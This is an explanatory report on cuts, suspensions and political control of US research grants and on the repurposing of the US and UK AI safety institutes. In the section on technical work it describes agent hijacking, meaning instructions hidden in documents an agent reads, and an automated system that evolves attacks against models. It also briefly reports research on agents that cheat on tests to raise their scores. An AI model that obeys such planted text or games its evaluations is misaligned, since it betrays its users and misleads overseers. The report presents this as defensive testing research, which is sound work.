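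The agencies then made the researchers' case easier to prove. According to Farella Braun + Martel, the NSF and four other agencies admitted in July 2026 that they had chosen to cancel grants that expressed, or that they presumed to express, "viewpoints disfavored by the Administration". The Energy Department admitted that it had ended 283 grants in states that voted for Kamala Harris, and spared 340 in states that voted for Trump, solely because of the states' politics. The Justice Department still maintains that the First Amendment does not cover competitive grants, as Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings* reported.

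On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, with no recorded dissent. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court turns down Trump’s plan to cut off UC research grants* (2026) values the grants at issue at about $150 million. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants related* cites the government's figure of $59 million. The $59 million counts only the money remaining on the grants, which probably explains the difference.

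The refusal leaves the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force but does not endorse it. The ruling is also preliminary, because the court decided only that the researchers are likely to win. Courts elsewhere are not bound by it, although Claudia Polsky, one of the researchers' lawyers, expects them to find it persuasive. She thinks it will help professors at California State University, who sued in October over their own NSF grants. According to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026), the district court had not yet ruled on the Energy Department's cancellations as of late November, and the government could appeal again after a final judgment.

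The ruling protects AI safety researchers unevenly. A scientist who loses a grant on racial bias in medical software could argue that the agency was punishing a viewpoint. An interpretability researcher would have trouble making that argument, because a method for examining a neural network does not obviously express a political view. If the agency says only that its priorities have changed, the interpretability researcher may have only a claim for money. The ruling therefore gives the least protection to the most technical work, which was also the least likely to be flagged by keyword searches in 2025.

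### Suspensions and closures since the first rulings

The NSF has also stopped payments without calling it termination. In late July 2025, a month after Lin's first order, it "indefinitely suspended" numerous grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, citing allegations of antisemitism on campus and unlawful racial preferences in admissions. The agency argued that the order covered only terminations, but Lin ruled that an indefinite suspension is "functionally identical" to a termination for the researcher, as Higher Ed Dive's *Judge orders NSF to restore cut funding to UCLA* reported. The NSF restored the money, but one professor said the project had already lost a potential graduate student worker because of the suspension.

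In April 2026 the NSF suspended at least 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley. One was a $1.4 million grant for museum exhibits on the knowledge of the Indigenous Ohlone people. Jedda Foreman, one of the researchers who had sued, helped lead the project. The NSF had cancelled the grant in 2025 and restored it under Lin's order. When it suspended the grant, the NSF raised concerns about "foreign funding". Foreman said the project had received none, and the NSF declined to comment.

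Ross (2026), in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, argues that the agency was targeting the university itself, citing the wide range of subjects the 18 grants cover. He does not prove this, and the NSF may have had evidence that it did not share. But if he is right, the suspensions threaten technical AI research more than the diversity cuts did, since they do not depend on a project's subject. They may also be harder to challenge in court, because Lin's ruling on the Los Angeles suspensions enforced the part of her order concerning form letters (*Thakur v. Trump*, N.D. Cal. 2025), a part that the Ninth Circuit has since reversed.

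Suspensions are also harder for outsiders to count. Ross explains that public grant records omit them because they are not final decisions, and that the NSF has not updated its list of terminated grants since June 2025. In May 2026 his project detected the first outright NSF termination since the previous year, which appeared to concern diversity.

The Ninth Circuit distinguished between closing a programme and singling out grants within it, which leaves the government the option of closing whole programmes. In April 2026 the NSF announced that in fiscal 2027 it would eliminate its social science directorate, which distributes about $247 million a year. Researchers and university departments sued in November, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*. They cite the law that created the NSF, which directs it to support the social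 sciences, and the agency's failure to give an official reason for the closure. The plaintiffs say that the NSF has already stopped its competitions for basic social science and reassigned almost all of the directorate's staff.

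## Withheld funds and political control of grant decisions

The NSF held back $1.4 billion in fiscal 2026, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. Researchers received far less than Congress intended, even though Congress had refused to halve the agency's budget and the NSF terminated few grants.

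### How money stalls before it becomes a grant

The NSF "obligates" money, or commits the government to pay it, only when it signs an award. Until then, officials at the agency or at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can slow the money down without announcing a cut. Scientific American reported that in the spring of 2025 the NSF had received only about a quarter of that year's appropriation.

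The slowdown was worse in 2026. Grant Witness (2026) found that the NSF made no awards from 4 to 12 June. Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026) reports that by mid-September the NSF had awarded 6,200 grants, compared with 8,600 at the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. The agency had obligated $6.3 billion, 22% less than a year earlier.

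Part of the delay occurred because Congress did not pass the 2026 budget until January. NSF employees gave that explanation to the staff of Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman. She said she later learned that the agency meant to direct much of the money to unspecified administration priorities, according to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*. Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, cites a report in Nature that the White House was withholding $1 billion for a project called Grand Research Challenges. Mainly for that reason, the NSF planned to issue 46% fewer grants than its 2021 to 2024 average.

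The Stand Up for Science Foundation cites an October report in Chemical and Engineering News that also puts the withheld sum at $1 billion. The New York Times figure may be higher because it includes money the agency had simply not awarded by the end of the year. House Republicans said at a June hearing that the NSF's total funding was "very commensurate" with previous years, but the September figures do not support that.

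It is unclear whether the NSF broke the Impoundment Control Act, which does not allow agencies to delay spending for policy reasons. When the NSF froze grants in 2025, Matthew Lawrence, an administrative law specialist at Emory University, told Scientific American that the freeze would be unlawful unless the agency gave Congress special notice. But an NSF spokesman said in October 2026 that the agency had moved the money to its own priorities, in line with the administration's. If so, the NSF may argue that it is spending the money on different research rather than refusing to spend it. Quinn reports that the agency does not have to return unspent money to the Treasury this year, so it still has time to spend it.

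Money that is about to expire raises a sharper legal question. In September 2026, days before the fiscal year ended, Trump asked Congress to cancel $810 million, most of it for refugees and other non-citizens. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that a president may not withhold funds past their expiry without congressional approval. Vought, the budget director, accused the office of becoming "hyper partisan". Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court let a similar $4.9 billion cancellation proceed in 2025 without ruling on whether the practice is lawful. NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026) lists research on climate change and minority groups among the programmes, but not research on AI.

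Even if the NSF eventually spends all its funds, laboratories will have lost some of a year's recruits. American research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, according to data from 55 of them in Deng's *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* (2026). Peter Stone, who heads the school of computing at the University of Texas at Austin, told Deng that he still applies to the NSF but is increasingly seeking money from companies such as Lockheed Martin and Honda.

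### Moving money between fields

Congress gave the NSF's research account $7,176.5 million in both 2024 and 2026. In *IMHO*, Joel Widder (2026) compares how the agency divided the money in each year and criticizes the changes. He is a policy analyst who has spent much of his career arguing for more NSF funding.

| Part of the research account | Change, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technology, Innovation and Partnerships | +46% ($618 million to $901 million) |
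| Engineering | −17% |
| Geosciences, without polar research | −22% |
| Biology | −27% |
| Social sciences | −40% |
| Computing, and mathematics and physical sciences | each down more than 5% |
| All six older directorates | −16% (−$860 million) |
| Whole account | no change |

Widder finds that all six older directorates, including computing, fell by more than 5%. Computing probably fared better than most. Engineering, geosciences, biology and the social sciences each lost more than the 16% average, so computing and the mathematical and physical sciences must together have lost less.

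The NSF spent about $1 billion on computing research in 2024, so even a 5% cut would remove about $50 million from one year's funding. That is more than the $44.6 million in cancelled computer science grants that Grant Witness lists. Such a cut is also harder to challenge in court, because a professor whose proposal is never funded has no termination letter to contest. No one can work out how much AI safety research was lost, because the money left the directorate before programme officers had chosen projects.

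The directorate that gained money, Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, works on turning research into products. Its extra $283 million is only a third of what the older directorates lost. Most of the rest went to cross-agency activities, polar research and the costs of running the NSF. The NSF has not explained the changes, but agency employees told Science magazine that they suspected some of the money was meant for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative that the 2026 appropriation does not mention.

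X-Labs will pay teams $10 million to $50 million a year under contracts with milestones, outside the rules for ordinary NSF awards. A team with that much money could test large AI models, which takes more computing power than an ordinary grant can buy. But a professor with two doctoral students working on interpretability is unlikely to win such a contract, and would normally apply to the programmes that the NSF cut.

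The NSF made many of these cuts late and quietly. According to higheredscience, in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, the head of one unit in the mathematical and physical sciences told programme managers on 18 June that their budget of about $260 million had fallen by 30%, with just over three months of the fiscal year left. Widder quotes another memo, which instructed programme officers to withdraw awards they had already recommended and said "Please do not communicate anything to PIs" (principal investigators, who lead the projects).

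### Who approves a grant

Trump's order of 7 August, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), gives political appointees a part in choosing individual projects. Each agency head must name a senior appointee to set up reviews of funding competitions and grants before the agency issues them. Appointees must use their "independent judgment" and may not routinely defer to scientists' recommendations. Peer review may continue but is only advisory. Where applicable, an award must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

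The order also requires agencies to review existing awards every year and to include "termination for convenience" clauses in their grants, so that they can end a project without alleging fault. The order is in force, but agencies must apply it within existing law.

A proposal to protect AI models against attack could do well under this test, because AI is one of Trump's priorities. A study of racial bias in hiring software might fail no matter how good the science is. The next president could reverse both results by announcing different priorities, without changing the order.

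Some appointees and White House officials already stop awards that scientists have approved, at least in medicine. Jennifer Troyer oversaw grants at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) until the end of 2025. She said awards she had signed came back because the health department, the budget office or the White House had flagged them "as not acceptable", according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). NIH spending ran about 44 days behind its usual pace in fiscal 2025.

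On 29 May 2026 the budget office and about 40 agencies proposed a rule that would make such reviews harder for a later president to undo. It would turn the government's guidance on grants into a binding regulation and require senior appointees to review discretionary awards (Akin Gump, *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes*, 2026). The regulation would override agencies' own conflicting rules as far as the law allows (Holland & Knight, 2026). Agencies could also suspend or end an award in the "national interest", with few procedural protections for the recipient (Greenberg Traurig, *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, 2026).

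A president can revoke an executive order in a day, but replacing a regulation normally takes a new proposal and a period for public comment. The 2026 proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). It was supposed to take effect on 1 October but is not in force.

The White House has also removed people who might have resisted. In April 2026 it fired the entire National Science Board, which directs and approves NSF funding decisions (van Deelen, *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets*, 2026). The seats were still empty in September. Widder argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that Congress made the firings easier in 2012, when it stopped requiring the Senate to confirm board members. The dismissals left the NSF without a board of outside members when it cut programme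 budgets two months later, but they did not give anyone new the power to choose ordinary grants, which the board did not review one by one.

The NSF has abolished its 37 divisions, whose directors had great authority over awards. An agency spokesperson said in *NSF faces radical shake up* (Science, 2025) that the NSF wanted fewer senior executive posts. Widder adds that scientists on loan from universities no longer hold supervisory jobs. These changes leave fewer senior people with the standing to defend a project that an appointee dislikes.

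### The administration's case

Trump argues in the August 2025 order that the government holds tax revenue in trust for the public and has paid too little attention to what its grants achieve. He says that outside researchers cannot reproduce many federally funded results, and that applicants who can afford expert help have an unfair advantage. He also accuses the NSF of spending millions on AI tools for censoring social media. MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026) reports that Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the budget office, says new grant rules would better align grants with the administration's priorities and clarify which officials have final approval.

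Voters cannot remove a peer reviewer, and review panels can be too cautious. NSF says its new funding competitions will offer awards of up to five years for ambitious work, and it is testing ways to find unconventional proposals that a panel seeking consensus might reject. Longer awards would suit alignment research, where a promising idea can take years to test, but they are less useful if a political appointee can end them at any time.

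*FY27 Science Budget* (Finkelstein 2026) presents the administration's policy as a realignment of research towards competition with China. A president can reasonably seek that, but members of Congress are elected too, and they had told the NSF how to divide its money. Voters also need to know who made a decision before they can hold that person accountable. They can find out when a named appointee rejects a grant in public, but not when programme officers are under orders not to mention a cut. The August 2025 order does not require appointees to publish their reasons.

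### Have agencies obeyed Congress's guardrails?

Under the final spending agreement for 2026, no NSF directorate was supposed to fall more than 5% below its 2024 level. All six older directorates fell further than that, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation reports that Senate appropriators have criticised the administration for ignoring the limit. The NSF also cut hundreds of programmes by 20% to 30% or more, months after Congress had passed the budget, according to the Science report that Widder cites.

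The budget office has been more careful when Congress has objected to a specific rule. It left universities' overhead payments out of its May proposal, citing congressional intervention. The stopgap law signed in September bars it from finalising the grant rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026) reports that the office was still consulting tribal governments in November. A ban on finalising a rule is easier to enforce than a spending floor, because a regulation must be published and opponents can then challenge it in court.

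The Senate's draft for 2027 would add more instructions. Its accompanying report rejects the closure of the social science directorate and requires the NSF to announce funding competitions on time. The House version contains far fewer instructions. The NSF could ignore instructions in a committee report, however, as it ignored the 5% floor.

Stronger proposals have stalled or would protect agencies other than the NSF. In September, Senators Patty Murray and Jeff Merkley tried to ban requests to cancel funds that were within 90 days of expiring, but Ron Johnson, a Republican, blocked the bill. Murray and Susan Collins are discussing protections for scientific review at the NIH, but the NSF is funded through a different spending bill.

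Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026) quotes Sam Berger, who wants Congress to put "a whole range of guardrails" into the next appropriations bill. The budget office can finalise the grant rule if lawmakers let the ban on it lapse on 11 December. If they renew the ban, the August 2025 order will still apply, because the ban covers only the rule.

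## How safety institutes were given new purposes

The US centre and the UK AISI both date from November 2023, when the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Both still test advanced AI models, and both have dropped "safety" from their names. In Britain, ministers narrowed the institute's focus slightly, and its alignment research then grew. The US centre took on new work on competition with China. In 2026 the White House removed one of its directors, and administration officials restricted what it could publish. Its appropriation stayed level throughout.

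### Aims in 2023 and after the renamings

The Commerce Department announced in November 2023 that the American institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also give researchers a place to study new risks and address known ones. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the original office as defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them. In its founding paper, the British government gave its institute three jobs: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and exchanging information with companies, researchers and other governments.

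The table compares those aims with the tasks that each government announced in 2025.

| | US centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Tests of advanced models; guidelines and voluntary standards; work with AI companies | Tests of advanced models; research on alignment and loss of control; exchange of information |
| Added | Comparisons of American and rival systems; searches for backdoors and foreign influence; resistance to foreign regulation | A team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office |
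| Dropped | Safety as a stated aim; standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Bias as a focus |

A topic can disappear from an institute's list of tasks while the research continues elsewhere. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, for example, still works on detecting deepfakes. As of March 2026, NIST planned a September release of the first tools and data for testing deepfake detectors.

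### From safety to security in Britain

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the British institute on 14 February 2025. His Labour government had inherited it from the Conservatives seven months earlier. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

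Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. That was not quite right, because the institute dropped biased outputs and discrimination, which the 2023 paper had listed among the effects on society to examine. It kept its other main subjects, including the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers, with partners that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The fund was surprising given the institute's new name, because alignment deals with danger from the AI system itself and not from a criminal or a hostile state, so it is not an obvious part of "security". Researchers who study bias had more reason to worry, because ministers had told them plainly that their subject was no longer a priority.

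### Lutnick's reasons for the American change

Trump revoked Biden's directives on AI in his first week back in office, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. He left the US AI Safety Institute in place, but nobody from it attended the AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

The administration almost kept the word "safety" in the office's name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that in late May 2025 the administration was planning to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before. On 27 May, Lutnick told an audience that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, and that the government would not regulate it, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute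 Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

A week later, Lutnick's tone had changed. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said these standards would no longer limit innovators.

The institute had no power to regulate anyone, so the complaint about regulation describes it poorly. Companies shared their models with it voluntarily under Biden, and they still do. Lutnick's worry makes more sense as one about how test results are used afterwards, because an office that only measures risks can make it easier for others to regulate. Obernolte, the Republican who wants to establish the centre in law, told a hearing in January 2026 that its evaluations help to create a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular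 industries, MeriTalk reported.

The new task list directed the centre towards "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also included looking for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour, but only in the systems of America's adversaries. Read literally, that task does not cover an American model that deceives its users, but the centre could still study such a model as part of its general work on security and national security risks.

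The tasks changed even less when the centre was given its third name in 2026. The list on NIST's page for the centre matches the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of the Information Technology Laboratory.

### Technical work that continued

Research on "agent hijacking" is a good test of continuity between administrations, because the institute published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025, as Biden was leaving office. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as reading email and booking meetings. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a document it will read. To study this, the institute built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files.

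The centre continued this work after Lutnick renamed it. It built a system that generates many attacks, keeps those that work best and varies them to find stronger ones. The system measures how much effort an attacker needs to break into each model, whereas a fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. The centre also serves its new purpose by using the system to compare American models with Chinese ones, and has reported that the Chinese models are much more vulnerable. The method would be useful to a safety researcher under either administration.

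The centre has also published research on how AI agents cheat in tests to get higher scores. This work is close to alignment research, since a cheating agent pursues the score instead of the task its makers intended.

The centre kept its access to companies too. In March 2026 it had agreements with three leading AI developers that allowed it to test models before and after release. The companies also waived their terms of service so that the centre's staff could try to defeat a model's safeguards. Transformer reported in July that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety.

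These facts support the view of Chris MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the 2025 change continued the institute's core mission under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Obernolte likewise said that the office had kept "many of the same functions" across the two administrations. But both men spoke before the White House's interventions of spring 2026.

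### Comparisons with Chinese models

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 names NIST in more than 25 of its recommendations. Some continue existing work, such as developing better methods for evaluating models and updating tests for national security risks. Another is for the centre to study advanced Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results "as appropriate".

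Here "alignment" means agreement with a government's propaganda, not alignment in the technical sense. The work would normally count as research on misinformation, a word that the administration, in the same plan, told NIST to remove from its risk management framework. The administration was therefore discouraging research on the subject in general but requesting it for Chinese models.

By March 2026 the centre described its priorities mainly in terms of competition. Its five focus areas were spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking the contest with China, helping people deploy American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Preventing harm to the public was not a separate item, although secure deployment covers part of it.

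The comparisons can still produce safety research. In July 2026 the centre assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall abilities similar to those of an American model released in December 2025. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models tested alongside it. But the model seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models of its type. These findings could help a bank decide whether to use GLM-5.2, whatever the government's reason for collecting them.

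The assessment's key findings did not mention censorship or propaganda. The following month, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, objected to such omissions in a letter to Lutnick. Khanna (2026) cited reports that the centre had stopped publishing information about censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, and asked whether it would test for them in future. Despite the omission, the centre may still be running these tests, and the words "as appropriate" leave officials free to keep the results private.

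Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School a month after the first renaming, argued that it was a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The centre's later priorities largely support his point about competitiveness. His point about long-term risk is less convincing, because the centre's work on hijacking and cheating will matter more as companies give AI agents more to do.

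### Two directors in three months

The White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI director after four days in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration at the time. None of the published accounts mentions any fault in Burns's scientific work.

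Because the centre tests Anthropic's models, an administration may want to check that the director has no conflict of interest. But many people qualified to run the centre have worked for one of the few companies that build advanced AI. If a past job with a company the administration dislikes disqualifies them, who can lead the centre will depend on the president's quarrels with those companies.

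Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns about a week later. Fall resigned in July after three months. The administration has not explained why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Khanna's letter first says that Fall resigned but later cites public reporting that the White House had ousted him.

Arvind Raman, NIST's director, then also became acting head of the centre, which still had no permanent director in early November. A part-time head can keep tests running but has less time to argue for the centre when the White House decides what to do about a dangerous model.

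### The halt to publication

The first restriction on publicity came in May 2026, when the Commerce Department removed from its website an announcement that the centre would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

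Trump signed that order on 2 June. It directs the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. One of them, the director of the National Security Agency, decides when to share the results with AI developers and researchers. Soon after the signing, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the order into effect. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

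There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computer networks could help criminals copy the method, and intelligence agencies might share more with the centre if it kept their information private. But these reasons don't justify withholding every assessment. The centre could publish a model's overall score and leave out the steps of an attack.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supports a larger role for the National Security Agency, but in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios he asked them to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models. OpenAI had also urged officials to preserve the centre's powers. The company wants a capable tester in government, but it also benefits if that tester is a civilian office it already knows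 rather than a security agency that might delay its products.

The halt was never complete. The centre released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and, in the same month, a joint test with UK AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Later, under its third name, the centre issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, according to a list of news items from NIST. The claim in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

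Since June, the centre has published only on Chinese models or general practice. In late 2024, it and UK AISI published the results of joint tests on two new American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The only reports on named models listed in NIST's March 2026 briefing were about the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the move away from reports on American models may have begun before the halt. The centre's research may be sound, but because it publishes the weaknesses of foreign models and not American ones, outsiders can't tell from its reports whether American models are any safer.

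### Influence without independence

The centre kept testing models but had little say in the administration's largest AI decisions of 2026. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but that its results had little effect on the decision. Presidential advisers and cabinet members debated the matter among themselves. In July the White House left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a programme that coordinates reports of software weaknesses across federal agencies.

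In November, the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The former officials did not say publicly what this reporting involves, so it could mean regular briefings or a chance for advisers to object to results. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the technology industry, but there is no public evidence that it has changed a test result.

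Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The case for more influence is fairly strong, because senior officials paid little attention to the centre's results in June. The case for more money is weaker, because Trump requested the centre's 2027 funding increase months before the reported arrangement.

Britain offers some support for the argument about influence. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The institute has also had an interim director who was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer finds that the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their leading models in 2026 list several weaknesses found by UK AISI but none found by the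 US centre. That comparison is imperfect because the US centre's agreements let it share its findings with companies confidentially.

The British example does not show that reporting to the White House would be harmless, because UK AISI has had a political leader's attention while outsiders could still read some of its findings. The US centre is gaining such attention after losing much of its freedom to publish, so it is harder for anyone outside government to notice if an adviser suppresses an inconvenient result.

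In October 2026, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to coordinate AI policy, which may decide what the centre does next. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the group was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The centre already has the agreements and some of the staff for that work. But Kupor also discussed private auditors who would report to company boards. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

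## Partisan labels and the rewording of research

Both institutes continued testing after the word "safety" was removed from their names, which suggests that some politicians object more to the word than to the testing. In the United States, Republicans object most clearly to research on diversity, fairness and misinformation. The phrase "AI safety" has fallen out of favour along with those subjects, but there is little sign that Republicans oppose the technical research it describes. Scientists and officials have responded by changing their wording, which can keep a project going but makes it harder for others to know what the government is paying for.

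### From required words to suspect words

Researchers tend to write what funders ask for. By law, every NSF proposal must explain how the project will benefit society. House Science Committee Democrats (2025) pointed out in a letter to the agency's director that the law accepts many kinds of benefit, from technology transfer to bringing more women into science. A task force that President Biden created in 2021 told science agencies to consider DEI in every part of their work.

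In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) checked old NIH awards for 235 terms that the agency reportedly began using to screen applications in December 2025. The share of new awards with at least one of the terms rose from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024. The share also rose among awards to the same scientists, so the terms partly reflect when a proposal was written, as well as its subject.

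In October 2024, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, working for Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, presented this vocabulary as evidence of political bias at the NSF. They listed 699 words and phrases under five headings: status, social justice, gender, race and environmental justice. They then used a computer program to search the descriptions of grants awarded since January 2021, and narrowed the results in stages.

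| Step | Grants left |
|---|---|
| All grants in the search | 32,198 |
| Remove grants with no listed term | 29,099 |
| Remove grants with only one | 25,981 |
| Keep grants whose words form a suspect phrase, such as "cultural bias" | 12,295 |
| Again remove grants with only one term | 6,580 |
| Remove scientific uses, such as the diversity of black holes | 3,514 |
| Read 1,461 grants individually and remove 31 | 3,483 |

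Nine in ten grants contained at least one listed term, so nearly all the sorting happened in later steps. The staff read fewer than half of the remaining grants individually. They concluded that 3,483 grants, worth $2.05 billion, promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist" ideas.

The staff rejected only 2% of the grants they read. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* reports a much higher rejection rate in a random sample. The gap probably comes from different definitions of a DEI grant. House Democrats found that most of the grants were on the list because of their statements about benefits to society. A physics project with one paragraph about recruiting women counts under a definition that includes such statements, but not under one that requires the research itself to be about DEI.

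In February 2025, two NSF officials told NPR (2025) that the agency was itself searching tens of thousands of grants for hundreds of DEI terms. The NSF later told a court that it had taken the terms directly from Cruz's report, according to the University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding*.

A DEI-related word raised a grant's risk of cancellation, but most grants with such words were not cancelled. Campus Reform's *NSF cancels $1.1B in grants, most tied to DEI programs* reports figures from the Urban Institute, a research organisation, showing that the NSF had cancelled about 4% of its active grants. Nearly 90% of the cancelled grants contained DEI-related words, compared with about 50% of the others. These figures imply that a grant with such a word had roughly a 7% chance of cancellation, and a grant without one had less than a 1% chance.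 Part of that difference reflects the subjects of the grants, but a scientist who saw those odds would have good reason to edit an abstract.

Lists like this can also grow without anyone deciding that a new topic is objectionable. Xie and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that NIH built its 2025 screening tool from words that appeared often in the grants it had terminated. If so, the tool could flag a harmless word just because it was common in those grants. In computer science, the same method could flag "trustworthy", a word used both by fairness researchers and by people who test whether a model resists attack.

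### Is AI safety a partisan subject?

Cruz's list had no term for AI safety, alignment, robustness or interpretability. It didn't include "fairness" or "misinformation" either, but it included "biases" and "discriminate". Both words have ordinary technical meanings in machine learning, where a bias can be any systematic error and a program that sorts photographs discriminates between cats and dogs. One AI project that the report singled out was a $5 million effort towards "gendered racial equity" in AI education.

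In March 2025 NIST sent new terms to the outside scientists who worked with its AI Safety Institute. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of a Wired report, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The removal of "AI safety" together with "AI fairness" is the best evidence that officials had come to see "AI safety" as their opponents' phrase.

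In May 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Consortium, the group these scientists belonged to. The National (2026) reports that NIST wanted the name to reflect new goals, including innovation and adoption. NIST's original invitation had described the consortium as open to organisations "interested in AI safety". Existing members now had to sign an amendment to their agreements.

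The work changed less than the name, and NIST said that much of it would continue. A list of task groups from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) includes one on bias and other limitations of generative AI. NIST also restarted the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Researchers who measure bias could therefore still take part, although the invitation did not mention fairness.

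The administration also objects to bias in AI. On 23 July 2025, the White House published an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* ("woke" is a mostly disparaging word for progressive views on race and gender). HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* describes its aim as protecting government tools from ideological bias. The order concerns the AI that agencies use, not grants, but it gives Republicans a reason to value some of the research they had criticised. A researcher can test whether a chatbot treats conservatives unfairly by changing one detail about the user and comparing the answers, and can test for bias by race or sex in the same way.

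That month, the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove certain topics from its risk framework, but safety was not among them. Fortune (2025) reported that Howard Lutnick had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing. Trump's request for a larger US centre also suggests support for the testing itself.

Trump expanded oversight of advanced AI in June 2026, although the Federal Register lists his order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Administration officials argued about how much to ask of companies rather than whether to examine their models.

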